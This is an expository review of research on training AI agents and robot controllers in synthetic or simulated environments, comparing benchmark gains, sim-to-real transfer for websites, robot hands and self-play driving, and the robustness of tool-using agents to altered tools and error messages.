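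Their results on OfficeBench, a simulated office suite, are stronger evidence of generalisation. The example tasks there used one application each, and the test tasks required two or three. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.2 before training, 25.9 after fine-tuning on the examples and 42.6 after fine-tuning on invented trajectories. (Qwen3-8B made an even larger jump, from 2.0 to 44.0, but its first score was near zero because the model fell into long, repetitive reasoning.)

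Li and colleagues also used o4-mini to simulate OfficeBench during reinforcement learning, both to answer the agent's tool calls and to judge the result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.6 after this training, compared with 44.7 after the same kind of training in OfficeBench itself. They attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. For example, when a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, the simulator's message described the conflict, while OfficeBench returned a fixed failure message. The agent kept its advantage in the test, which used the fixed messages, so the more detailed feedback in training did no visible harm. Li and colleagues still warn that a language model's simulations may differ systematically from real deployments.

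### Environments written in code

Whether invented replies are good enough depends on what the alternative is. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared them with working software. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, uses GPT-5 to write 1,000 small applications with databases behind them. From the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 first proposes scenarios, and a filter keeps those in which users create, change or delete records. For each scenario it writes ten tasks and then the parts those tasks require:

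- a database with sample records;
- a set of tools that read and change the database;
- a checking program for each task, which compares the database before and after an attempt.

If a part crashes, the pipeline returns the error message to GPT-5, which has up to five chances to repair the part. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. A hundred of them cost around $57 to generate, a tiny fraction of the price of one cloned website. But when two language models reviewed 100 of the applications, they reported bugs in 74 and 83 per cent of them, though they judged only 12 to 14 per cent of tasks impossible as a result. Partly because of these bugs, Wang and colleagues had a language model make the final decision on each reward after reading the checking program's findings and the trajectory.

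They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on 526 of these environments, then tested them on benchmarks that had not been used in the design. BFCLv3, a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model makes the right tool calls. MCP-Universe connects the agent to working services for maps, financial data and web browsing through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools.

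| Benchmark (score before → after training, %) | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.92 → 64.50 | 53.83 → 65.94 | 61.25 → 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 15.83 → 22.57 | 26.44 → 33.45 | 36.69 → 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.15 → 6.70 | 6.70 → 11.17 | 8.38 → 12.29 |

All nine scores rose, which is good evidence that the agents learned more than the quirks of their 526 applications. But most of the improvement on BFCLv3 came from simple tasks. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on tasks with the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those with the most. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, because training penalised malformed tool calls and Wang and colleagues gave every benchmark the same kind of interface that the agents had used in training. On τ²-bench the gain was more even, at 9.3 points for the shortest tasks and 4.5 for the longest.

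MCP-Universe is the only one of the three benchmarks that uses live services, and the success counts on it are small. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, which would mean that the 4B model went from 11 successes to 12, the 8B model from 12 to 20 and the 14B model from 15 to 22. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all three models improved. The 8B model improved most on finance and location tasks, and the 14B model on location and browser tasks. Success on web search tasks stayed at or below 4 per cent for all three models, which is unsurprising because Agent World Model excludes information retrieval. Wang and colleagues also left out the tasks that required a login to GitHub or Notion.

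In the comparison with invented environments, GPT-5 made up every reply, while the tasks and tools stayed the same. Agents trained with the working code scored higher overall on all three benchmarks and at all three sizes. Training with invented replies even lowered the 14B model's score on τ²-bench, from 36.69 to 31.39. These results seem to contradict Simia, where invented data matched or beat real data. The most likely explanation is that Simia's simulator could imitate example trajectories from the test domains, while GPT-5 had only descriptions of applications that do not exist. If so, invented environments work well mainly where someone has already recorded how the real environment behaves.

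A comparison with EnvScaler, another team's set of 191 coded environments, shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. The 8B model trained on EnvScaler scored 39.39 on τ²-bench, higher than the one trained on Agent World Model, but only 36.83 on BFCLv3, 17 points below the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with those in τ²-bench. Training in their own environments also fails to transfer if there are too few of them. The 4B model became much worse after training in only ten, probably because it adapted only to those.

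Training tasks do not have to resemble office work. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGym, a set of environments made from programming puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must find the number closest to K in a sorted list. Instead of writing a program, it calls one tool to learn K and the length of the list, uses another to look up one position at a time, and then submits an answer. Because each puzzle came with a correct solution, Du and colleagues could verify the environments automatically. They kept only those in which at least one of ten machine-written programs solved every test case with the available tools. This left about 13,000 environments, with an average of 44 steps per task.

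After reinforcement learning in CodeGym, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 8.7 points higher on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. CodeGym's puzzles contain no customers, refunds or flights, so the model can't have learned τ-Bench's subject matter there. The gain suggests that some of the skills a customer-service agent needs are general, such as keeping track of what earlier tool calls returned and continuing until it has enough information to answer. But τ-Bench is also a simulation, with a language model acting as the customer.

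### From copied websites to the originals

Microsoft's Fara-1.5 is a family of models that operate a web browser from screenshots. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, wanted it to handle email, calendars and bookings, which an agent in training can't safely practise on live sites. They therefore built six artificial sites for such activities. Building an artificial site and training on it took several stages:

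1. People used an existing site while the team recorded their sessions.
2. GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, wrote a working imitation from the recordings, with its own interface, server and database.
3. Human reviewers reported faults such as dead buttons, and the coding agent repaired them. This usually took three to five rounds.
4. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on the finished site. Verifiers kept the trajectories that were correct and efficient and in which the agent had consulted the user when it should.
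5. A smaller model learned to imitate these trajectories through supervised fine-tuning.

To test whether training on copies of websites helps agents on the real sites, Awadallah and colleagues randomly chose four sites from WebVoyager, a benchmark that runs on live websites. They copied Allrecipes (a recipe site), Apple's website, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models) and GitHub (which hosts software projects). As a baseline, they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, enough for it to learn to operate the browser. They fine-tuned a second version on the same data plus trajectories from the four copies, then tested both versions on tasks on the original sites.

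| Model (success rate on the live site, %) | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Baseline plus training on the copies | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Finished Fara-1.5-9B | 96.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that a software agent can learn something in an artificial environment and use it on a live service. The trained model improved on every original site, even though the copies did not fully reproduce the originals' advertisements, delays, changing content and layouts. It had over a third fewer failures than the baseline.

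The experiment was small, though. The percentages are consistent with a total of 150 tasks, of which the baseline completed 110 and the second model 125. If these are treated as two independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is roughly 1 to 19 points. The true effect is probably positive, but it could be much smaller or larger than ten points.

The experiment also doesn't show what the model learned. Its training was both longer than the baseline's and different, and there was no third model trained on the same number of extra trajectories from copies of unrelated sites. The gain could therefore come partly from general practice with a browser and partly from knowledge of the four sites, such as where GitHub puts its search filters. That knowledge is useful to a developer who can copy the sites that matter, but it would not help an agent on a site that nobody has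 copied. The transfer table also has no scores from inside the copies, so it is impossible to calculate the sim-to-real gap.

Awadallah and colleagues conclude that artificial sites can substitute for real ones where the open web offers no training data, but they tested this on four sites where it does. No user was available during the live tests to approve a purchase or supply personal details, so the test software answered Fara-1.5's questions by telling it to continue without inventing information or taking an irreversible step. Nobody has yet shown that an agent which learned to send email or confirm bookings on an artificial site does so correctly on a real one. The theoretical guarantees also fail for these actions, because the agent can't undo them.

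Awadallah and colleagues also report how well skills transfer in the other direction, from the open web to artificial sites. Their previous model, Fara-7B, had trained only on the open web. It averaged 18.8 per cent on new tasks in the six artificial sites, ranging from 11.5 on the site for managing machine-learning experiments to 34.3 on the scheduling site. Fara-1.5-9B, which had trained on these sites, averaged 71.8, and the GPT-5.4 agent that produced its training examples averaged 79.4. The researchers take this as confirmation that skills from the open web do not easily extend to sites that require a login.

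The contrast exaggerates the point because Fara-7B is an older model, and its developers trained it never to submit a form or take the last step of a payment. It would fail a task that counts as complete only once an email is sent, however well it can navigate the site. A fair test would train Fara-1.5's base model on the open web alone and let it complete these final steps. The 71.8 is also the weakest kind of evidence, because it comes from new tasks on the sites used in training.

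Trajectories from live websites made up 60 per cent of the final Fara-1.5's training data, and those from artificial sites about 13 per cent. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites, the 9B version scored 63.4 per cent, up from 34.1 for Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the artificial sites, but they had also switched to a newer base model, a stronger agent to imitate and better verifiers, so the size of that part is unknown.

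### Is realism worth paying for?

Most of these environments are cheap because a language model built them, but Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* that agents trained on simplified worlds and contrived tasks may learn tricks that work only there, while a detailed and realistic world teaches habits that carry over. All six researchers work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft as part of its suite of training environments, so the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

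Corecraft simulates the support desk of an online retailer of computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 connected records, including orders, warranties, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. It also reproduces some of the flaws of a real business's systems, such as incomplete records, conflicting timestamps and a search that returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more. Experts wrote each task and a list of specific criteria that a good answer must meet. In training, a language model checked each answer against the list, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

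The team trained GLM 4.6, a large open model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks. On 150 held-out tasks, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 25.37 to 36.76 per cent. The scores on other benchmarks rose as well:

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single tool calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
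| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail result is the least surprising, because Corecraft and the retail part of τ²-bench both simulate customer support for an online shop. Toolathlon is a harder test of transfer, with 108 tasks that span 32 applications and include managing a cluster of servers and grading coursework. Some of the applications are live services, such as Google Calendar, and others run locally. Mehta and colleagues ran each task three times. GLM 4.6 solved 10 tasks on all three attempts before training and 19 afterwards, so it became more consistent as well as more capable. It remained weak on tasks involving the note-taking application Notion or monitoring systems.

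These results show that training in Corecraft transfers, but they don't show that it transfers better than training in a cheaper environment would, because Mehta and colleagues did not train GLM 4.6 in one. They list as future work a comparison with versions of Corecraft that have synthetic tasks, simpler criteria or fewer records.

Comparisons across studies can't fill the gap because the models differ so much in size and starting point. On the retail part of τ²-bench, GLM 4.6 gained 7.4 points after training in Corecraft. Agent World Model's machine-written environments gave the 4B Qwen3 model 10.3 points and the 8B model 6.8, but the 14B model, which started at 65.35, lost almost two. Crude environments may be enough to teach a weak model the basics, and a model that already has them may need something more like Corecraft. That would fit Agent World Model's small gains on long tasks. The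 results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model as large as GLM 4.6, with 357 billion parameters, learns more from any environment.

### The studies by level of evidence

DreamGym and Simia share a separate level between held-out tasks and independent benchmarks, because the test software was new to the agent but the training material came from the same benchmark or the same domains as the test. Toolathlon also has its own level, because only part of its software is live. Scores are success rates in per cent, before and after synthetic training unless otherwise marked in the table.

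| Level of evidence | Study | Synthetic training | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic tasks | Mehta and colleagues | Corecraft, an expert-built support desk | New Corecraft tasks: 25.4 → 36.8 |
| | Awadallah and colleagues | Six artificial sites, mixed with live-web data | New tasks on the same sites: 71.8, against 18.8 for an older model trained on the open web |
| Benchmark that the training data imitated | Chen and colleagues | DreamGym, a learned simulator | WebArena-Lite: 9.1 to 14.5, against 6.1 to 7.3 for the best conventional methods |
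| | Li and colleagues | Simia, invented trajectories | τ²-bench airline and retail, Qwen3-8B: 23.8 → 49.3 (35.7 with the example data alone) |
| Independent simulated benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Agent World Model, 526 coded applications | τ²-bench, 8B model: 26.4 → 33.5 |
| | Du and colleagues | CodeGym, converted programming puzzles | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-32B: gain of 8.7 points |
| Partly live services | Mehta and colleagues | Corecraft | Toolathlon: 18.8 → 25.6 |
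| Live service | Wang and colleagues | Agent World Model | MCP-Universe, 8B model: 6.7 → 11.2 |
| | Awadallah and colleagues | Copies of four websites | The four originals: 73.4 → 83.4 |
| Production use | None of the six | | |

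## What has robotics learned from training in simulation?

Engineers train some robot controllers entirely in simulation and then test them on physical machines, which gives the real-world score that most studies of software agents lack. These tests show that a controller can learn a difficult skill in simulation and use it on hardware. They also show that simulated scores can be very misleading. In one experiment, two policies did about equally well in simulation, but one was five times as good as the other on the robot.

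### How domain randomisation works

OpenAI used domain randomisation, the practice of varying a simulator's properties during training, on a five-fingered robot hand that learned to turn a block and to solve a Rubik's cube. The procedure that Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe has five steps:

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it. OpenAI's team sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, then adjusted the simulation until the fingers moved in much the same way.
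2. They choose which properties to vary and a range for each.
3. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a value for every property from its range. One attempt may have a small, light cube and weak gravity, and the next a large, heavy cube and a slow response from the motors.
4. The policy practises by reinforcement learning. It does not receive the values, so it has to infer what matters from how the cube behaves.
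5. Engineers run the finished policy on the real robot without further training.

OpenAI's team varied the physics of the scene, such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube. They also varied the hand's defects, including the delay between command and movement and the slack in its motors. They added noise to the policy's observations and used randomly generated networks to stand in for unmodelled physical effects. A separate network located the cube in camera images, and for it they varied the lighting, camera angles, materials and background. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is about 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

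### Choosing the range

In an earlier project, OpenAI's researchers set the range of each simulated property by hand. They spent months guessing ranges, testing the policy on the robot, adjusting the ranges and training again. They automated this for the Rubik's cube project. Training began with a single environment that matched their measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range, drew the others at random, and recorded how many goals the policy reached. If the average over enough attempts was above an upper threshold, the program moved that edge outwards by a fixed amount, and if it was below a lower threshold, the program moved the edge inwards.

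The range therefore grows as the policy improves. But after the initial calibration, the procedure does not compare the range with reality, so only a test on the real hand can show whether it is wide enough.

The team measured how much a narrow range reduced performance on the simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row.

| Range of variation in training | Mean successes in simulation (500 trials) | Mean successes on the real hand (10 trials) |
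|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large, with longer training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest, with longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-set range and the large automatic one, because those two policies trained for the same time with the same settings. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation, where the test used the ranges it had trained on, but about five times worse on the robot. The last two policies had more training as well as wider ranges, so the wider ranges may not explain all of their improvement. The policy trained on the small range had a smaller sim-to-real gap than the one trained on the large range (19.6 successes against 27.2), but only because it did poorly both in simulation and on the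 robot.

When trained on images without variation, the camera network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, about the same as random guessing. With variation, the average errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

Randomising the simulation over too wide a range mainly slows training. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with the range fixed from the start, wider ranges took longer to learn. They suspect that a hard enough task with a wide enough range would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would almost never succeed and so would get no useful signal. Widening the range gradually avoids much of this slowdown.

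A policy trained on a wide range of conditions also needs time to identify the ones it is in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. The hand was also more likely to fail early in a trial. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down again. They could also predict from its internal state, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The theoretical guarantee for domain randomisation depends on this use of memory.

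### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's Cube result is old for robotics, but still useful because the team reported success rates by difficulty. A conventional program calculated the moves, and the policy controlling the robot hand had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The real hand worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips.

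The team tested each policy in ten trials, all using the same sequence of 43 moves, which is as many as the hardest scrambles require. In most trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

| Range of variation in training | Source of the face angles | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
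| Automatic, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, widest range, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy as in the row above | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The hand completed the full sequence in two of ten attempts (20 per cent), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. If every move was equally risky, a 20 per cent chance of completing all 43 moves implies about 96 per cent success on each, so the hand was fairly dependable at single moves even though it usually failed the full sequence.

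The policy still made several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they did not measure how often it succeeded. It was more sensitive to lasting changes in the hardware. A policy from OpenAI's earlier project averaged 18.8 successes at turning a block, but 4.0 when the team retested it after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

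### Why walking transfers more easily than hammering

Training in simulation has a better reputation for walking than for manipulation. In November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee used this contrast in his newsletter, Understanding AI, to explain why AI has changed some kinds of work much more than others. His example of success is Figure, a humanoid robot company, which said that it had gathered years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours and that its real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Figure has an obvious interest in that claim, and Lee does not give the number of trials or falls.

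Lee's explanation comes from Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, who pointed out that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor stays still, so it is easy to simulate, but a hammer moves in the hand, and a simulator has to calculate all the forces and friction between them. If those calculations are slightly wrong, a robot may learn a grip that works only in simulation. Lee expects ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine to cause worse problems, and he thinks most of the valuable jobs for robots are more like hammering than walking.

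A 2026 experiment by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley supports the idea that moving objects is difficult for robots. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, three AI coding agents each tried to develop a policy for pushing a T-shaped block into position. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. The researchers attributed the failures to the robot's dynamics, friction and the way the object moved. Coding agents in the project reached success rates of up to 99 per cent on manipulation tasks by testing and improving their policies on real robots. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much harder the real task is than of how well a policy trained only in simulation transfers.

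Transfer from simulation is harder when a robot has to move an object, but it can still partly succeed, as it did with OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. The cube is hard to simulate because its 26 outer pieces press and rub against each other, and OpenAI's team made only a rough attempt to match its physics. Varying the simulation during training was still enough for some success with a real cube.

A static surface does not guarantee transfer either. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested robot designs rather than trained policies, but its results are direct evidence about simulators. AI coding agents designed small robots to cross obstacles such as ramps, steps and gaps, and wrote a fixed timetable of motor commands for each robot. The MIT team then built the designs that had passed in simulation. The first 15 had passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but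 none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped the boards less than expected, frames sagged and joints came apart. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the load it could hold in the simulator.

An AI agent then corrected the simulator, using bench measurements and videos of real runs. Of the 86 new designs that passed in the corrected version, 57 (66 per cent) crossed the real course in at least one of up to three tries. The success rate fell from 77 per cent at the easiest level to 68 at the middle level and 42 at the hardest. The team's total of 135 robots also includes early attempts and redesigns. After the agents watched videos of the failures at the two easier levels and redesigned those robots, the combined success rate at those levels rose from 73 to 93 per cent. The new designs faced the same obstacles, so this increase measures recovery from a known failure.

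The first 15 designs all failed, probably because the simulator was inaccurate and the agents had searched it for designs that passed. Such a search favours designs that benefit from the simulator's errors, and reinforcement learning can favour policies in the same way. But RoboBuilder's robots had no sensors, so they could not respond when a wheel slipped. A walking policy with sensors can adjust its next step. Sensor feedback may therefore explain as much of the success of walking policies as the passive floor does.

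Simulators also need rich and varied scenes, which better physics alone would not provide. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist quoted in MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*, says that creating scenes that capture the complexity of the real world remains a challenge. A robot trained in a perfect simulation of one kitchen can still be unprepared for a different kitchen.

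### Driving among copies of itself

Driving is like walking in that the ground stays still, but other road users react to what the driver does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one policy controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at a time and learned from all of them. This method is called self-play, and programs have used it to master games such as Go by playing against themselves.

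The team varied the simulated drivers' behaviour by giving each one a different mix of rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying signals. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The policy received the other drivers' positions and speeds, but not what they were trying to do. In effect, the team applied domain randomisation to behaviour as well as to physics. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

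The researchers then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

All three benchmarks are simulations. The scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but a standard mathematical model of driving then controls the other vehicles, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of the policy as driving among human drivers needs qualification. These scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds. The third benchmark, CARLA, has longer routes, but Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's own, so some of the road layouts may have been familiar.

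In the study, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in Gigaflow itself, under easier conditions than in training. They reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements, let the policy act more often, and set every road user to put safety first. The result shows that careful copies of the policy rarely collide with one another. For comparison, the researchers give a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, but those drivers had to deal with other people, bad weather and whatever they failed to see. Gigaflow gives its policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with no camera images to interpret. The researchers state that their work took place entirely in simulation, and that methods for moving policies to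 reality will be needed before anyone can make claims about the physical world. They cite work on four-legged walking and drone racing as examples of such methods.

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, aiming eventually to drive a real car in the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the team's two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. The team did not replicate Gigaflow exactly, as their networks were about a tenth of the size and were trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving on a map of Tartu.

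When the policies were moved from their training simulator to another, CARLA, they at first made no meaningful progress because they steered too much or too little. They could drive there only after the team randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration in training by up to 10 per cent in either direction, without giving the policies the values. Differences between the two simulators' rules still caused problems. In most of the red-light violations that the team examined, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as an offence and the training simulator did not. In the others, the car had learned to avoid the penalty by going round the stop line in the oncoming lane. Moving to a real car could easily cause more problems, since even small differences between simulators caused these.

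Other researchers have objected to Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises its reliance on synthetic maps and on vehicles that all handle alike, although the second criticism is hard to reconcile with the original study, which varied the vehicles' turning circles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play driving policies all learned from simplified lists of objects, and trains from images instead. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that a policy trained only with copies of itself may drive in ways that people do not expect, and so fail to coordinate with them safely, a problem that more realistic images would not solve.

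### Robots at work

Records from robots in daily use would be better evidence than any of these tests. Ideally, an operator would publish the hours worked, the number of failures and human interventions, the cause of each, and how the controller was trained. Independent figures like these are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and companies that sell robots.

One such company is Burro. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Machine Design*, draws on eight years of deployment data and names sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments among the conditions that simulation had not predicted. Burro has a commercial interest in presenting its field experience as valuable. A list of such conditions can help engineers improve a simulator, but it doesn't measure how often robots fail. It also isn't evidence about the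 effects of synthetic training unless the robots learned in a simulator.

### From hammers to office work

Lee extends his argument from robots to office workers. He argues that programming and mathematics have small sim-to-real gaps because programming languages have exact rules and a program called Lean can check proofs automatically. Most other office jobs involve dealing with people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI agents will overrun law, finance or social work in 2027 as they overran software engineering in 2026. He acknowledges contrary evidence from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which models produce professional documents, where the best score rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year.

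Lee's point about software is sound. A physics simulator only approximates a floor, but a developer can run the same accounting program in training that a company uses. If the version, settings and data are the same, the copy will normally respond exactly as the original does, which no robot simulator can match. This applies to much office work as well as programming. However, the developer needs access to the program itself, since a website rebuilt from the outside is only an imitation, and the copy goes out of date when the original changes. An exact copy of the software also leaves out what its user wants, which is a problem even in programming.

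Nobody can copy a client or a colleague in this way. An organisation also has exceptions, rivalries and priorities that aren't recorded in any database, and its members change their behaviour in response to the agent. Self-play driving supports Lee's view, because researchers worry about the difference between simulated and human drivers even though the rules of the road are public and the possible actions few.

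The comparison with hammering is weaker in other respects. OpenAI's robot hand handled a real Rubik's cube without an accurate model of one, because its training covered a wide enough range of simulated cubes. Simulated customers might likewise be useful without matching any particular person, if they vary in the ways real customers do. A language model can also draw on its pre-training, which the hand lacked. Developers can add records of real use too, as DeepSeek does. Lee describes the equivalent for robots as slow and expensive, but office software already records much of what people do with it.

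His argument is therefore more useful for predicting which tasks will have large gaps than for forecasting what will happen in 2027. If he is right, an agent should lose little performance when it moves from a copied program to the original, and much more when real people replace simulated ones.

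## Which differences between training and real conditions break tool-using agents?

An agent trained on an exact copy of a program is still unprepared if the original starts returning errors or its developers rename its functions. Controlled tests suggest that such changes lower accuracy more than badly worded requests do. In one benchmark, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when requests were reworded or contained typing errors, by about 30 when tool calls failed, and by about 40 when tool descriptions were misleading, although a questionable scoring rule inflates the last figure. A second study found that agents trained by imitation cope worse with most changes than agents trained by reinforcement learning, but that both kinds follow the order of steps they learned even when the instructions reverse it.

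### Twenty-two ways to disturb a tool call

For *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 test cases. In each task, the agent receives one request and must call the right tool with the right values. The researchers tied each alteration to a fault that developers had reported on GitHub or to a published study. They tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from OpenAI.

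| What changes | A reported fault | Example from the test | Mean loss in points (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | An agent copied a user's typing error into a tool name, and the program crashed | Typing errors in the request | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Which tools are available | Two servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software froze | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 15 (−1 to 20) |
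| How tools are described | A search filter with a misleading description returned every record | The user wants the cheapest option, and a dearer tool has "Budget" in its name | 41 (32 to 51) |
| How tools respond | Default settings in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, let an agent wait forever for a reply | The first call returns a timeout message | 29 (17 to 58) |

The models averaged 66 per cent on the original tasks, so a loss of 41 points leaves about one correct answer in four. The losses are approximate, because each one compares a score on altered tasks with the score on all 199 originals, and some alterations suited only some tasks. Each change to the tool descriptions, for example, applied to an average of 116 tasks. If those tasks were harder to begin with, the changes did not cause all of the loss.

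Both scores come from simulations, although Zhou and colleagues call these losses a sim-to-real gap. In the altered tasks, the agent receives edited text and fixed error messages instead of responses from a working service. The reported faults show that such problems occur, but not how often, or how a model behaves when they do. The duplicate tool names froze the software regardless of what the model might have chosen.

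### Requests with errors in them

Altered text lowered performance only slightly on average, but typing errors lowered it by about 8 points. Rewording the request lowered it by about 2 points, and rewording the descriptions of tools and their parameters lowered it by less than 1 point.

Typing errors probably matter more than rewording because agents copy parts of the request into their tool calls. Zhou and colleagues told the model that introduced the errors to leave names alone, but it still changed "John" to "Jonh" in one medical appointment. If the agent passes on the misspelt name, the booking is wrong even though the agent understood the request. The instructions for rewording also protected names, numbers and dates, so rewording rarely caused this problem.

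The same weakness can cause many more errors when the user and the tool work in different languages. Liu and colleagues cite multilingual tests in which GPT-5 made about twice as many errors with Chinese requests as with English ones. AgentRobustBench does not vary the language, so the small loss it reports for altered text does not cover this case. AgentRobustBench also cites earlier work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, who rephrased requests and changed the available tools in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Performance fell by 13 to 19 per cent, and many of the errors were wrong values in the tool's fields.

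### Tools with misleading names

Adding similar tools under different names lowered the models' scores by about 9 points, and adding a second tool with the same name lowered them by about 17. Only the 32-billion-parameter version of MUA-RL scored higher overall with these extra tools, and its one-point gain was well within the margin of error.

Models lost more, 36 points on average, when they had to choose between tools on price or speed. In these tests, the user asked for the cheapest or quickest option, and two tools could do the job. One had a name that suggested savings or speed, but its description showed that it was the worse choice. When the researchers replaced the suggestive name with a neutral one that ended in a number, the average loss fell to 26 points, so choosing by name explained only part of the loss.

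Two other changes to tool names lowered scores by 55 points on average, but the scoring is questionable. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the correct tool is originally `country_info.capital`. Zhou and colleagues kept that tool but added `cou_info.cap` and made it the only correct answer. A model that still called `country_info.capital` scored zero. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards familiar names. But the user didn't mention cost or speed, and so would have no obvious reason to prefer the abbreviated tool.

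Without these two alterations, the average loss from misleading descriptions is 31 points instead of 41. The two are also among four alterations for which Zhou and colleagues found no exact match among reported faults. An agent handling the cracked-kettle refund could still meet the more realistic version of the problem if, for example, the shop had two refund tools and the one called "fast refund" was slower.

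### Calls that fail

To test how agents respond to failure, Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of the first tool call with an error message and gave the model another turn. A model got full credit if it then made the correct call and none if it gave up. The researchers describe the differences between error types as small compared with those between models, but the averages for each error type range from 14 to 49 points.

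| Error message | Mean loss in points, 21 models | Loss for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reply could not be read | 14 | 4 |
| Timeout | 15 | 9 |
| Server error | 23 | 10 |
| Reply has missing or extra fields | 30 | 19 |
| Too many requests | 43 | 64 |
| Credentials invalid or expired | 49 | 61 |
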